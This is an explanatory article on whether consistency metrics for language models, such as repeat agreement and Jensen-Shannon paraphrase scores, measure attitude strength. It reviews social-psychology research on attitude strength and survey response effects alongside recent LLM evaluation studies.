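# Do consistency metrics for language models measure attitude strength?

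## What is attitude strength, and why look for it in a model's consistency?

In social psychology, an attitude is a person's evaluation of something, such as a policy or a politician. Attitude strength is how long that evaluation lasts, how well it resists argument and how much it affects what the person thinks and does. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also produce evaluations when people ask them contested questions, and some researchers want to know how firm those evaluations are. The easiest measure to compute is a consistency metric, which scores how similar a model's answers are when someone repeats, rewords, reformats or translates a question.

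Suppose an evaluator asks a model whether the law should let doctors end the life of a terminally ill patient who requests it. She words the question fifty ways, and the model answers yes every time. She reports that the model firmly supports euthanasia.

Suppose a user offers the same model one mediocre counter-argument and its answer changes to no, or a hospital asks it to draft guidance on end-of-life care and the draft contains no trace of the view. Neither result would contradict the fifty answers, but either would make "firmly" an odd word to use. To reach her conclusion from her data, the evaluator must also assume that when a model's answers stay the same across wordings, they also last, resist pressure and affect what the model does. That may well be true, but it is a factual claim about models that the fifty answers do not test.

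### What makes an attitude strong

Tormala and Rucker (2025), in *Attitudes*, define an attitude as a person's general evaluation of a target, which can be almost anything, such as a candidate, a law or a brand. The evaluation has a direction (for, against or neutral) and can be mild or extreme. Attitudes with the same direction and extremity can still differ in strength. For example, two voters may like a candidate equally, but one may abandon her after a single attack advert while the other canvasses for her.

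Psychologists turned to attitude strength because attitudes repeatedly failed to predict behaviour. Tormala and Rucker describe a 1934 study in which Richard LaPiere found that hotel and restaurant owners across the United States reported decidedly more negative attitudes to serving a Chinese couple than they showed when one arrived. By 1969, Allan Wicker had concluded that attitudes predict behaviour poorly in general. According to Miller and Peterson's *Theoretical and Empirical Implications of Attitude Strength* (2004), researchers then began to ask which attitudes predict behaviour, instead of whether attitudes do. Anyone studying language models faces much the same problem, because a model's answers to questions may not predict what else it does.

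Researchers generally found that strong attitudes predict behaviour and weak ones do not. Jon Krosnick and Richard Petty's standard 1995 definition, quoted by Miller and Peterson, describes strength as "the extent to which attitudes manifest the qualities of durability and impactfulness". Durability consists of persistence (the attitude is still there months later) and resistance (it survives an attempt to change it). Impact consists of influence on thinking and behaviour. A person with a strong attitude in favour of euthanasia would still favour it next year, would not change their mind at the first good objection, would be biased when reading new evidence on the subject, and might write to a legislator about it.

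These four features are related. An attitude that fades before the occasion to act cannot guide the action, so persistence is partly a precondition for influence on behaviour. *Testing predictors of attitude strength as determinants of attitude stability* (Conner, Wilding and Norman, 2022) cites earlier studies in which more stable attitudes predicted later behaviour better, and one suggesting that stable attitudes may predict it over as long as ten years. This link is probably the best reason to take consistency in models seriously. In people, though, the stability that goes with action lasts for months, and the evaluator with her fifty wordings has measured consistency over an afternoon.

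### Attributes that go with strength

Watching an attitude for a year is slow and expensive, so psychologists usually measure something quicker and treat it as a sign of strength. These strength attributes include:

- certainty, how sure a person is of the evaluation;
- importance, how much the person cares about it;
- accessibility, how quickly it comes to mind, which researchers measure by timing the reply;
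- extremity, how far it lies from neutral;
- ambivalence, how far the person has both good and bad reactions to the same thing, which usually signals a weaker attitude.

None of these is strength itself. Luttrell and Sawicki (2020), in *Attitude strength*, separate the features that define a strong attitude from the attributes that only predict one. They also review conditions under which an attribute fails to predict strength or has the opposite effect.

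William McGuire's work on "cultural truisms", which Tormala and Rucker describe, shows that an extreme attitude may not be durable. People agreed as strongly as the scale allowed that it is good to brush one's teeth every day, but they were very easy to persuade otherwise because they had no practice in defending the belief. Presumably they would also have agreed with fifty rewordings of the toothbrushing question, although McGuire's finding does not show this.

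Repetition alone can also increase accessibility, an attribute of attitude strength measured by how quickly people report an attitude. Russell Fazio and colleagues had some participants report their attitudes to a set of puzzles once, while others reported them and then copied their answers onto two more forms. The second group later reported their attitudes faster. Tormala and Rucker report that more accessible attitudes tend to predict behaviour better. But *Emerging perspectives on the structure and function of attitude strength* (Eaton, Majka and Visser, 2008) cites work by Berger in which repeated expression made attitudes more accessible without making people more certain of them, and in which people with highly accessible attitudes were no more likely than others to act on them.

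Conner and colleagues tested eight attributes side by side. They surveyed 477 British adults three times, a month apart, from December 2020, about precautions against COVID-19 such as wearing a face covering. They checked each attribute against two of the defining features, stability over time and the link between attitude and behaviour, and most were related to both. When the researchers analysed all eight together, only two still affected how well attitudes predicted behaviour: importance, and the size of the gap between what people thought of a precaution and how they felt about it. Once they also allowed for stability, only importance still had an effect. Stability therefore seems to account for some of the attributes' influence, which favours consistency measures, but it does not capture everything that importance adds.

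A consistency metric looks more like an attribute than a defining feature, because it is quick to obtain and might or might not predict the outcomes that matter. In 1996 John Bassili, a psychologist who worked on survey methods, distinguished between asking people about their attitude ("how certain are you?") and measuring a property of how they respond, such as the delay before they speak. A consistency score is of the second kind, since the evaluator computes it from the model's answers without asking how sure it is. Miller and Peterson report that Holbrook and Krosnick later measured knowledge, ambivalence and accessibility in both ways. The two versions of each attribute were virtually uncorrelated and predicted different outcomes. If the human pattern carries over to models, evidence that a model's stated confidence predicts the outcomes that matter would not show that its consistency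 does, or vice versa.

### One construct or an umbrella term?

Certainty, importance and other features of attitude strength tend to correlate, but only modestly, which led to a long argument about whether they all reflect one underlying property. Eaton and colleagues call the two camps "lumpers" and "splitters".

Some researchers look for a small number of factors behind the many attributes of attitude strength. Pomerantz, Chaiken and Tordesillas (1995), in *Attitude Strength and Resistance Processes*, used two factors. Commitment is attachment to one's position, and embeddedness is the attitude's connection to a person's self-concept, values and knowledge. Even these two had different effects. Commitment was associated with more selective elaboration (roughly, thinking through information in a one-sided way), while embeddedness was associated with less of it and with more searching for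 new information.

Krosnick and others sided with the splitters in 1993. They used confirmatory factor analysis, which tests how well a structure specified in advance fits the data, and got a better fit by treating the attributes as separate but correlated. The choice of technique matters a great deal, as Eaton and colleagues show with data that Penny Visser collected on capital punishment and abortion. An exploratory analysis, which lets the factors emerge from the correlations, put importance and knowledge on one factor. Visser then ran a confirmatory test of that structure on the same correlations. On an index of misfit where anything up to 0.06 is acceptable, the model with one shared factor scored 0.37 for capital punishment and 0.39 for abortion, while a model with two separate constructs scored 0.03 and 0.06.

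Eaton and colleagues conclude that more factor analysis will not settle the matter, and they propose testing whether two attributes have the same causes and effects. In one election study, people who considered a policy attitude important were more likely to say they intended to vote, and so were people who were certain of their attitude. Only importance predicted whether they actually voted. Certainty had a separate effect, in that people who were certain were less willing to consider any candidate but their own acceptable. Importance and knowledge also had different effects. When people read conflicting evidence on an issue, those who knew a lot about it tended to become more moderate, while those who cared a lot about it changed their views less.

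A 2006 review by Visser, George Bizer and Krosnick found no two attributes with common causes and fully overlapping effects. Eaton and colleagues therefore argue that "attitude strength" is an umbrella term for several kinds of outcome that come about in different ways. The evidence seems to favour them, and Tormala and Rucker also hold that the attributes do not reflect a single latent construct. *Attitude Strength: What's New?* (Petty and colleagues, 2023) reviews research suggesting that some persuasion techniques may work better on strong attitudes than on weak ones, so resistance to change depends partly on who is persuading and how. The research also suggests that weak attitudes can lead to more extreme behaviour when the weakness feels threatening.

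For models, this means that "does consistency measure attitude strength?" is several questions. A consistency score could predict whether a model keeps its answer when someone argues against it, but not what the model does when it drafts the hospital's guidance. The turnout result also shows why stated intentions are not enough. If the study had measured only what people said they would do, certainty would have seemed to predict voting, though less strongly than importance.

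### Reliability, validity and criterion

Measurement specialists use three terms for such questions, and a car's fuel gauge can illustrate them. Reliability is the degree to which a measure gives the same result when someone repeats the measurement. A gauge jammed at half full is perfectly reliable, because it always shows half full. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the thing it is named for, here the fuel in the tank. The jammed gauge has no validity, but the driver can't discover this by rereading it. She needs a criterion, which is an outcome she observes separately from the gauge, such as how many litres it takes to fill the tank.

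A measure needs some reliability to be useful. If a model's answers change with every rewording, no single answer is a good guide to the rest. High consistency removes that worry, but it leaves open whether the measure tracks anything. To test whether consistency reflects attitude strength, an evaluator would have to compare it with the four defining features of attitude strength, observing each one in some way other than asking the original question again.

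### How a model produces an answer

Some of the reasons a model's answers might stay the same don't apply to people, because they come from how a model generates text. Given a prompt, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Software then samples, or picks, one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most probable one. In effect, the software raises each probability *p* to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one.

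Suppose that after the euthanasia question the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.4. At a temperature of 1, about thirty runs in fifty will produce a yes. At 0.5, the probability of yes rises to about 0.69. As the temperature approaches zero, the model answers yes practically every time, just as it would if yes had started with a probability of 0.99. An evaluator who works at temperature zero and records only the answers cannot tell these two cases apart, and her fifty wordings will all agree as long as yes is even slightly more likely than no in each. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and sampling then affects the reasoning too.

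The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which includes people arguing every side of the euthanasia question. In post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant by training it on example conversations and rewarding the outputs that human raters or automated graders prefer. They can use this stage to set how the model handles a whole class of questions, for instance by training it to decline to take sides on contested moral issues. The model may then give a very steady answer, but the steadiness does not show whether the answer also resists argument or guides what the model does.

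An evaluator can study attitude strength in a model without deciding whether models have minds, because "attitude" can mean just the evaluation that the model's answers express. She can then look for the defining features of strength. She can argue with the model and see whether its answer changes, or give it a task where the view ought to make a difference and read what it produces. Persistence is harder to test. The numbers that make up a trained model stay fixed between conversations, so asking the same model again in a month tests very little. A long conversation or further training would test more.

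The attributes are harder to apply to models. Psychologists have decades of evidence about what tends to follow when a person says that an issue matters to her personally. An evaluator who gets the same sentence from a model would have to check it against the model's behaviour, like any other output.

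## What do consistency metrics compute?

Consistency metrics differ in what the evaluator changes from one answer to the next and in the formula for scoring the answers. Differences in the formula can give the same model a perfect score on one metric and the worst possible score on another.

### What the evaluator changes

*Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) defines four kinds of consistency: across paraphrases, across related questions on a topic, between multiple-choice and open-ended answers, and across translations. A fifth kind is consistency across repeated runs of the same prompt. In each case, the answers may differ for reasons that have little to do with a weak attitude.

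| Family | What changes | Another reason the answers may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Nothing | The software happened to sample a less probable answer |
| Paraphrases | The wording | The new wording means something slightly different |
| Related questions | The question, within one topic | Someone can reasonably answer the questions differently |
| Answer format | Multiple choice or free text; the order or labels of the options | The model follows the position of an option, or a grader misreads the free text |
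| Translations | The language | The translation is imperfect |

These other reasons are fairly common. Moore and colleagues had GPT-4 write their paraphrases. When they checked the English ones on controversial topics by hand, they removed only three of 657. But bilingual annotators agreed that all the paraphrases in a set had the same meaning for only 69% of the German, Chinese and Japanese sets. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) reuses some of the study's English questions and excludes 19 of 108 pairs from its main scoring because the rewording changed the scope or strength of the question, for example by replacing "should" with "necessary". A model may answer such a pair differently because the two questions differ in meaning.

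This can happen even more easily with related questions. Moore and colleagues ask, for example, whether euthanasia is morally acceptable and whether people could misuse it if it became legal. A convinced supporter could say yes to both. The scoring labels each answer as for or against euthanasia, and a yes to the second question presumably counts as against, so she would look inconsistent.

A model can also agree with itself because it gives the same answer to most questions. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) put Swiss ballot questions to eight models in the country's four languages. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four on 97.9% of votes, and Mistral did so on only 50%. Grok and Qwen tied at 83.3%, but Grok voted yes only 6% to 17% of the time, depending on the language, while Qwen voted yes about half the time. If each model's answers in the four languages were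 independent of one another, all four would still match on about 61% of votes for Grok, because it usually votes no, but on only about 12% for Qwen. The 83.3% score is therefore much better evidence for Qwen than for Grok that the model's answers depend on the question.

*Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) covers several answer formats. It uses five direct prompts about the same post by a politician, such as whether the model agrees with or supports it, and two open-ended settings in which the model replies to the post or comments on it.

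A good score in one family of metrics does not guarantee a good score in another. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) compared how much models' moral judgements varied over repeated runs with how much they varied between answer formats. The rank correlation was only 0.25, in an analysis the study describes as exploratory.

### Repeat agreement

Repeat agreement is the simplest metric to write down. Suppose a model answers yes to a question with probability *p* on each run. Two runs agree if both produce a yes, which has probability *p*², or if both produce a no, which has probability (1 − *p*)². So

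repeat agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)².

If *p* is 0.6, repeat agreement is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. If *p* is 0.9, it is 0.82, and if *p* is 0.99, it is about 0.98. The lowest possible value is 0.5, which occurs when the model is equally likely to say yes or no.

The formula depends only on *p*. It equals ½ + 2(*p* − ½)², so repeat agreement measures how far the model leans from an even split. An evaluator who treats the lean as the attitude's extremity and repeat agreement as its strength counts the same quantity twice. Two models that both say yes 90% of the time will have the same repeat agreement even if one changes its answer at the first objection and the other never does. McGuire's work on toothbrushing showed that people's extreme attitudes can also be easy to change.

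A longer response scale would partly separate how consistent a model's answers are from how extreme they are. A model that picks "slightly agree" on every run has perfect repeat agreement but a mild position. The score would still measure only the spread of answers to one prompt, which depends on the temperature as well as the model.

Results also depend on how many runs the evaluator compares. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) ran each query five times on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 at a temperature of 0.2, and over half of the queries produced inconsistent answers. The subjective task was predicting which emoji goes with a tweet, so the result is weak evidence about values. The criterion was also strict, because a model that gives its most common answer 87% of the time will give it in all five runs only about half the time.

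### The Jensen-Shannon score

Moore and colleagues wanted a score that uses the model's probabilities instead of just its final answers. For a multiple-choice question, they read off the probability that the model gives to each option letter, so that one paraphrase might produce 90% yes and 10% no. They then compute the score in three steps:

1. Find the centroid, the single distribution that is closest on average to the distributions for all the paraphrases.
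2. Measure how far each paraphrase's distribution lies from the centroid.
3. Average those distances. Zero means that the distributions are identical, and higher scores mean less consistency.

The measure of closeness is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions, P and Q, with their average, M. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of P from M is the sum of P × ln(P/M) over the answer options. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average of the Kullback-Leibler divergences of P and Q from M.

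Suppose a model's probability of answering yes to the euthanasia question is 90% on one paraphrase, 50% on a second and 10% on a third. By symmetry the centroid is 50/50. The midpoint between the first paraphrase and the centroid is 70/30, and the calculation runs:

- for the paraphrase, 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.3) = 0.116;
- for the centroid, 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.3) = 0.087;
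- the average of the two is 0.102, and its square root is 0.319.

The third paraphrase mirrors the first, so its distance from the centroid is also 0.319. The second paraphrase is exactly on the centroid, so its distance is 0. The average of the three distances is about 0.21.

The formula that Moore and colleagues print has no square root, but they seem to have used one to calculate their maximums. They report a maximum of about 0.46 for a complete reversal, where the model is certain of yes on half the paraphrases and certain of no on the other half, and about 0.56 when there are three possible answers. With natural logarithms, the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence gives these values, while the divergence itself gives 0.22 and 0.32. Moore and colleagues probably used the Jensen-Shannon function in SciPy, a widely used Python library, or an equivalent. That function returns the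 square root, and its documentation gives 0.4645 for the distance between a certain answer and an even split.

If the model gives yes a probability of 50% on every paraphrase, the three distributions and their centroid are identical, so the score is 0. A model with no view therefore gets a perfect consistency score, although its repeat agreement would be 0.5, the worst possible.

Moore and colleagues chose this property to distinguish a model that is undecided every time from one that is certain every time but keeps reversing itself, because counts of final answers can confuse the two. That choice seems right for studying the effect of wording. But the score measures how much the wording moves the model, so an evaluator who wants to know whether the model favors one answer overall needs a second number.

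### Are models as consistent as people?

Moore and colleagues applied the score to 3,793 questions on 180 topics, or more than 8,000 questions on over 300 topics counting translations. They tested models current in 2024, including Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-4o, and compared them with 165 people in the United States. Of those people, 84 answered related questions on a topic and 81 answered paraphrases.

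Large models were about as consistent as the human participants or more so, although the researchers had expected them to be unstable, as earlier work had mostly found. Averaged over topics, the inconsistency score for related questions was 0.29 for people and 0.19 for Llama 3. The models were also more consistent on uncontroversial topics such as Thanksgiving than on controversial ones. Llama 3 tended to be less consistent on the same topics as people, with an inconsistency score of about 0.4 on euthanasia and 0 on women's rights. This similarity would be a little surprising if consistency had nothing to do with attitudes, although some of it may come from the questions. Few people who support women's rights would object to equal pay for equal work, whereas many supporters of euthanasia worry about misuse.

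The comparison with people is less favourable to models than it looks. The participants could only answer yes or no, while the researchers had exact probabilities for the models. If a model's probability of yes moves from 60% to 40% between two wordings, its inconsistency score is about 0.07. A person who wavers by the same amount, and so answers yes to one wording and no to the other, scores 0.46. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that they probably overestimated human inconsistency, and the gap narrowed when they used a score based only on final answers.

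The other surprise was that base models, which have been through pretraining but not post-training, were generally more consistent than the assistants built from them. Llama 3 was an exception on paraphrases. On related questions, its base version averaged 0.12 against 0.19 for the assistant, where lower scores mean more consistency. The base version was also about equally consistent across topics, with scores between 0.07 and 0.20. If consistency measured attitude strength, Llama 3 would have held firmer views on euthanasia before post-training than after it.

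Flat answer distributions could explain this. A base model may spread its probability fairly evenly over the options whatever the question, which produces a low Jensen-Shannon score, indicating high consistency. Suppose yes always means support, and a model gives yes a probability of 67% on half of a topic's questions and 33% on the other half. The model scores about 0.12, even though its more probable answer is yes on half the questions and no on the rest. A model that is certain on every question and takes the same side on four out of five scores about 0.27, so it is rated less consistent.

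Flat distributions would also produce the narrow range, since a model that always spreads its probability across answers can neither give the same answer with certainty every time nor switch completely from one answer to another. Moore and colleagues leave the cause open, and post-training might instead have taught the assistants to draw finer distinctions, such as between morality and law. One way to check would be to rescore both versions using only their most probable answers. If flatness is the explanation, the base models should lose their advantage.

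### Necessary is not sufficient

Moore and colleagues assume that consistency "is a necessary condition to have a value". On that assumption, inconsistency can rule out that a model has a value. If a model answers yes with certainty under half the wordings of a question and no with certainty under the rest, it is hard to attribute any view to it.

Passing the test establishes much less, because a model that is at 50% on everything will get a good paraphrase score, just as a model with a firm view should. Moore and colleagues say that consistency is not sufficient for the behaviour they care about, since a model would also need the right values to be consistent about. A high score is good evidence of attitude strength only if models without a firm view seldom get one.

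The "necessary condition" is plausible for true paraphrases but doubtful for related questions, since someone can support euthanasia and still worry about its misuse.

### Why other studies find models unstable

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, reached a much less favourable conclusion than Moore and colleagues. They tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They kept the questions the same and changed the presentation, either by reversing the order of the response scale or by asking for the option's number instead of its text. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was the standard deviation between people's answers in 15 countries.

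In a second experiment, models rated pairs of job application letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite cultural values. The ratings were unstable in many cases but not all. Asking the models for reasons before they rated the letters made a large difference when the letters contrasted long-term with short-term thinking, but almost none when they contrasted attitudes to hierarchy.

Khan and colleagues also revisited a finding by Mantas Mazeika and others that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than lives in others. GPT-4o again favoured some nationalities on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but on a five-point scale it chose "no preference" for every pair of countries. An evaluator who used only the four-point scale would therefore have reported a ranking that depends on the lack of a neutral option.

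The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because Moore and colleagues mostly changed the question itself, while Khan and colleagues changed how the model had to answer. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) made both kinds of change in one experiment, with models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Its score is the share of a question's prompt variants that produce the most common answer.

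| Change to the prompt | Factual questions | Opinion and value questions |
|---|---|---|
| Near-synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |
| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Option labels | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Layout | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Order of options | 0.485 | 0.328 |

The models mostly kept their answers when the wording changed but changed them when the options were reordered. A model that always picked the first option would score 0.25 over four rotations of a four-option question, so 0.328 is not far above what position alone could produce. Qwen was more consistent than the other models. The paraphrases in this study reworded the instruction accompanying each item, which is probably an easier test than rewording the item itself.

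Kamal and colleagues' score has the opposite weakness to the Jensen-Shannon score. They ran models at temperature zero and recorded only the final answers. If a model's probability of yes alternates between 52% and 48% over four variants, its answers split two to two, which is the lowest possible score for a yes/no question. The Jensen-Shannon score for the same model would be about 0.01, which is nearly perfect.

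More recent work also finds that rewording is a mild test. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), paraphrasing produced a statistically significant shift in models' preferences in 10% of comparisons, while changing the deployment context did so in 37%. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reworded a 62-item political questionnaire by translating it through German. Models' answers to the two versions had correlations of 0.79 to 0.97, depending on the model and language. Some estimates of the gap between a model's positions in two languages still changed substantially, because answers can shift in the same direction and remain highly correlated.

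The evaluator who used fifty wordings therefore chose one of the easier kinds of consistency test to do well on. Her result would be stronger evidence if it also held when she reordered the options or switched from multiple choice to free text.

### Factual questions have an answer key

Researchers can check whether consistency predicts accuracy on factual questions, because they know the right answers. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, tested a metric called cross-contextual consistency, which compares a model's answers to a question with and without a harmless sentence on the same subject in front of it. For example, they preceded a question about which record a singer released in 2019 with a remark that artists can release records in any year. They sampled 30 answers to the plain question and 30 to versions with added sentences. The metric is 1 minus the distance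 between the two sets of answers, measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

The researchers then used a statistic called AUROC to test how well the score separated right answers from wrong ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Over 16 models, the average AUROC was 0.917 for arithmetic problems, 0.823 for short factual questions and 0.597 for multiple-choice questions on statistics. Agreement between repeated runs and agreement across paraphrases also predicted correctness, though less well. Asking the model how confident it was gave AUROCs close to chance on all six benchmarks, between 0.490 and 0.542.

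This is good evidence for consistency measures. It shows that the consistency of a model's answers can provide information that the model's self-report does not, and that slightly changing the prompt reveals more of this information than only repeating the same prompt.

The result may not transfer to attitudes, though. Consistency probably predicts correctness in part because a question has one right answer and many wrong ones, so a model's answers tend to vary when it is guessing. They can vary less when there are only a few options, and the two multiple-choice benchmarks had the lowest AUROCs of the six (the other was 0.722, for common-sense questions). The benchmarks differ in other ways too, so this is only suggestive. A yes/no question about euthanasia has just two options, and neither is the right answer in the sense that Wu and colleagues could use.

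Wu and colleagues also found questions on which models were consistently wrong, including a large cluster in the statistics benchmark. They could identify these only by checking the responses against an answer key, which evaluators studying attitudes don't have.

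## Do people with strong attitudes answer consistently across wordings?

Pollsters have long assumed that people with firm views give the same answer however an interviewer words the question. Stanley Payne wrote in his 1951 handbook on survey questions that "if people feel strongly their replies should come out about the same". The evaluator who tries fifty wordings reverses this assumption, inferring a strong attitude from steady answers. That inference works only if people with weak attitudes change their answers more than people with strong ones when the wording changes.

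Survey researchers use the term "response effect" for a change in answers that comes from the wording, order or form of a question. In *Attitude Intensity, Importance, and Certainty and Susceptibility to Response Effects*, Krosnick and Schuman (1988) tested whether response effects are smaller among people with stronger attitudes. They found no reliable evidence of this, with one exception.

### Twenty-seven experiments

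The experiments ran in telephone surveys of American adults between 1974 and 1984. In each, a random half of the respondents heard one version of a question and the other half heard a different version. Everyone then answered a follow-up about how strongly they felt, how important the issue was to them or how certain they were. The researchers used the follow-up to separate people with stronger attitudes from those with weaker ones, and compared how much the answers differed between versions in each group.

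Krosnick and Schuman expected wording changes to affect people with weaker attitudes more, for three reasons. Intense, important and certain attitudes tend to be more extreme, so a small change in what an answer option seems to mean should not make people choose a different one. These attitudes also come to mind more clearly, which leaves less room for the question to suggest an answer. Finally, they are harder to change by persuasion, so they should be less affected by questions that contain an argument.

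The table shows how many more percentage points the weaker group shifted than the stronger group. A negative number means the stronger group shifted more. The *z* column gives the distance from zero in standard errors, and distances below about 2 could easily be due to chance.

| What changed | Example | Experiments | Extra shift in the weaker group | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the answers | Oil will run out in 15 years, or there will be plenty in 25 | 4 | 2.8 | 0.68 |
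| Order of the questions | Two questions about abortion | 5 | 2.8 | 0.70 |
| Tone | "Forbid" or "allow" speeches against democracy | 2 | −10.0 | 1.54 |
| A counter-argument | Gun permits, with or without a mention of owners' rights | 9 | −2.8 | 1.04 |
| Agree/disagree or a choice of two views | Whether individuals or social conditions cause crime | 4 | −5.4 | 1.49 |
| A middle option | Marijuana penalties, with or without "about the same as they are now" | 3 | 17.2 | 4.80 |
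| All experiments | | 27 | −0.4 | 0.24 |

Overall, the two groups differed by 0.4 points, opposite to the expected direction (*p* = .82). Some experiments used two follow-ups, which made 31 tests in all, and 15 of them came out in the expected direction. The changes of version affected both groups, with an average effect of about 13 points across the experiments. The *z* score implies a standard error of a little under 2 points for the overall difference, so the experiments could have missed a small average advantage for strong attitudes, but probably not one of more than 3 or 4 points.

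For three of the wording changes (tone, counter-argument and agree/disagree), people with stronger attitudes shifted more. When Krosnick and Schuman combined those experiments, the difference was 4.5 points and statistically significant. They give this result little weight, which seems right, since they picked out the three types after seeing the results. The two experiments on tone had very different results. In the first, people who were very certain shifted by 17.0 points and the rest by 18.9. In the second, which measured intensity rather than certainty, people with more intense feelings shifted by 21.7 points and the others hardly at all.

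### The abortion experiment

One early result seemed to strongly support the pollsters' assumption. In August 1979, interviewers asked whether a married woman who wants no more children should be able to get a legal abortion. Half the respondents heard this question first, and the others heard it after a question about abortion when there is a strong chance of a serious defect in the baby. Hearing the question about the defect first usually makes people less willing to say yes to the one about the married woman.

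Support fell from 68% to 58% among respondents who were very certain of their feelings about abortion, and from 68% to 40% among those who found the issue difficult. Sorting people by how much the issue mattered to their vote gave similar results, with a shift of 7 points among those to whom it mattered more and 23 points among those to whom it mattered less.

The researchers repeated the experiment three times with the certainty question:

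| Survey | Shift among the very certain | Shift among those who found it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| August 1979 | 10.1 | 28.1 |
| January 1981 | 15.1 | 17.8 |
| October 1981 | 7.6 | 12.1 |
| July 1983 | 25.0 | 22.0 |

None of the repeats came close to showing a significant difference between the groups. A fifth experiment, on whether Japan and the United States should be allowed to restrict each other's imports, also showed no significant difference, and the certain group shifted more (30.7 points against 22.7). Krosnick and Schuman looked for a feature of the 1979 survey that could explain its different result, found none, and attributed the result to chance.

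That may be a little too dismissive. With about 150 people in each cell, a single experiment of this kind has a margin of error of roughly 16 points on the difference between groups, so three failures to find a significant difference are weaker evidence than they seem. The less certain group shifted more in three of the four abortion surveys, and the average difference across all four was 5 or 6 points. Certainty might somewhat reduce this particular effect.

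Even so, the evaluator would learn little about a respondent's certainty from his consistency. Suppose that the shift in each group equals the share of people whose answer depends on the order of the questions. (The true share could be higher, because people who move in opposite directions cancel out.) If a respondent is equally likely to be certain or uncertain, learning that his answer does not depend on the order raises the probability that he is certain from 50% to 56% on the 1979 figures, and to 51% on the January 1981 figures.

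### The middle option

Offering a middle option was an exception, because it affected people with weaker feelings more. In one experiment, interviewers asked whether penalties for using marijuana should be more strict or less strict, and told half the respondents that they could also say "about the same as they are now". Offering this option raised the share who gave the middle answer by 23 percentage points among people with weaker feelings and by 10 points among those with stronger feelings. A second marijuana experiment and one on the Vietnam War gave similar results, and the pooled difference between the two groups was 17.2 points.

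Krosnick and Schuman treat the effect of offering a middle option as a special case. People think more often about issues that matter to them, which tends to make their attitudes more extreme, so fewer of them are near the middle. If that explanation is right, adding a middle option mainly measures how extreme people's attitudes are. It is still the only one of the six changes that reliably separated people with strong attitudes from people with weak ones. Paraphrasing a question while keeping the same answers leaves this change out. When Khan and colleagues added a middle option by giving GPT-4o a five-point scale, its apparent preferences between nationalities disappeared.

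### Why would a strong attitude shift?

Krosnick and Schuman concede that the follow-up questions are only moderately reliable, so they may have failed to pick out strong attitudes. But they cite other studies in which the same kinds of measure predicted resistance to persuasion, stability over time and the link between attitudes and behaviour. So the measures could predict the outcomes that define strength while failing to predict consistent answers across wordings. Unreliable measures should also have produced a weak relationship in one direction, but the direction here kept changing.

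They also checked whether the wording might affect only people who care a moderate amount, and not those who care a great deal or not at all. Where the follow-up had enough categories to test this, they found no such pattern. The version of the question might also have influenced the answer to the follow-up, so in two experiments they re-interviewed the same people months later with the other version and used the follow-up from only one interview. Strength still made no reliable difference.

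They conclude that most response effects probably don't involve a change of attitude. Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, suggest how an answer could change while the attitude stays the same. In their account, people interpret the question, recall relevant beliefs and feelings, form a judgement from them, and turn the judgement into one of the available answers. Wording can affect any of these four stages.

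A respondent who is quite sure that abortion should be legal when there is a serious reason for it may still answer differently depending on which question comes first. If she is first asked about a serious defect in the baby, not wanting more children may seem a weaker reason by comparison, and she may say no where she would otherwise have said yes, even though her conviction about serious reasons has not changed. Similarly, even someone with firm views on trade may feel obliged, in fairness, to say that Japan should be allowed to restrict American imports if he has just said that the United States should be allowed to restrict Japanese ones.

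A respondent with hardly any view can also answer consistently. They may pick the first answer that seems acceptable, then pick it again under another wording because the rewording didn't make a different answer more attractive.

### Replies with better measures

The 27 experiments mostly measured strength with a single question, and later researchers tried to measure it better. In *The Moderating Influence of Attitude Strength on the Susceptibility to Context Effects* (1998), Lavine, Huff and colleagues had respondents complete several measures of strength and, three weeks later, take part in an experiment on the effect of preceding questions. People with weak attitudes showed a significantly larger effect on one of the two issues. A second experiment measured strength by how closely an attitude was tied to the person's other attitudes, and the result was similar. In a third, the effect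 varied with strength when the researchers measured strength with many items covering several attributes, but not when they used one item.

This is the best evidence from people for the evaluator's inference. It suggests that Krosnick and Schuman may have missed a real relationship because a single question about certainty or importance measures too little of what makes an attitude strong.

Two years later, Bassili and Krosnick (2000) also combined several attributes in *Do Strength-Related Attitude Properties Determine Susceptibility to Response Effects?*, but did not find that the combination reliably predicted whose answers would shift. They added how quickly people answered and how extreme their attitudes were. Some individual attributes did predict some response effects, but a different attribute mattered for each. They take this as a sign that response effects have different causes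 and that the attributes are distinct, as Eaton and colleagues also argue.

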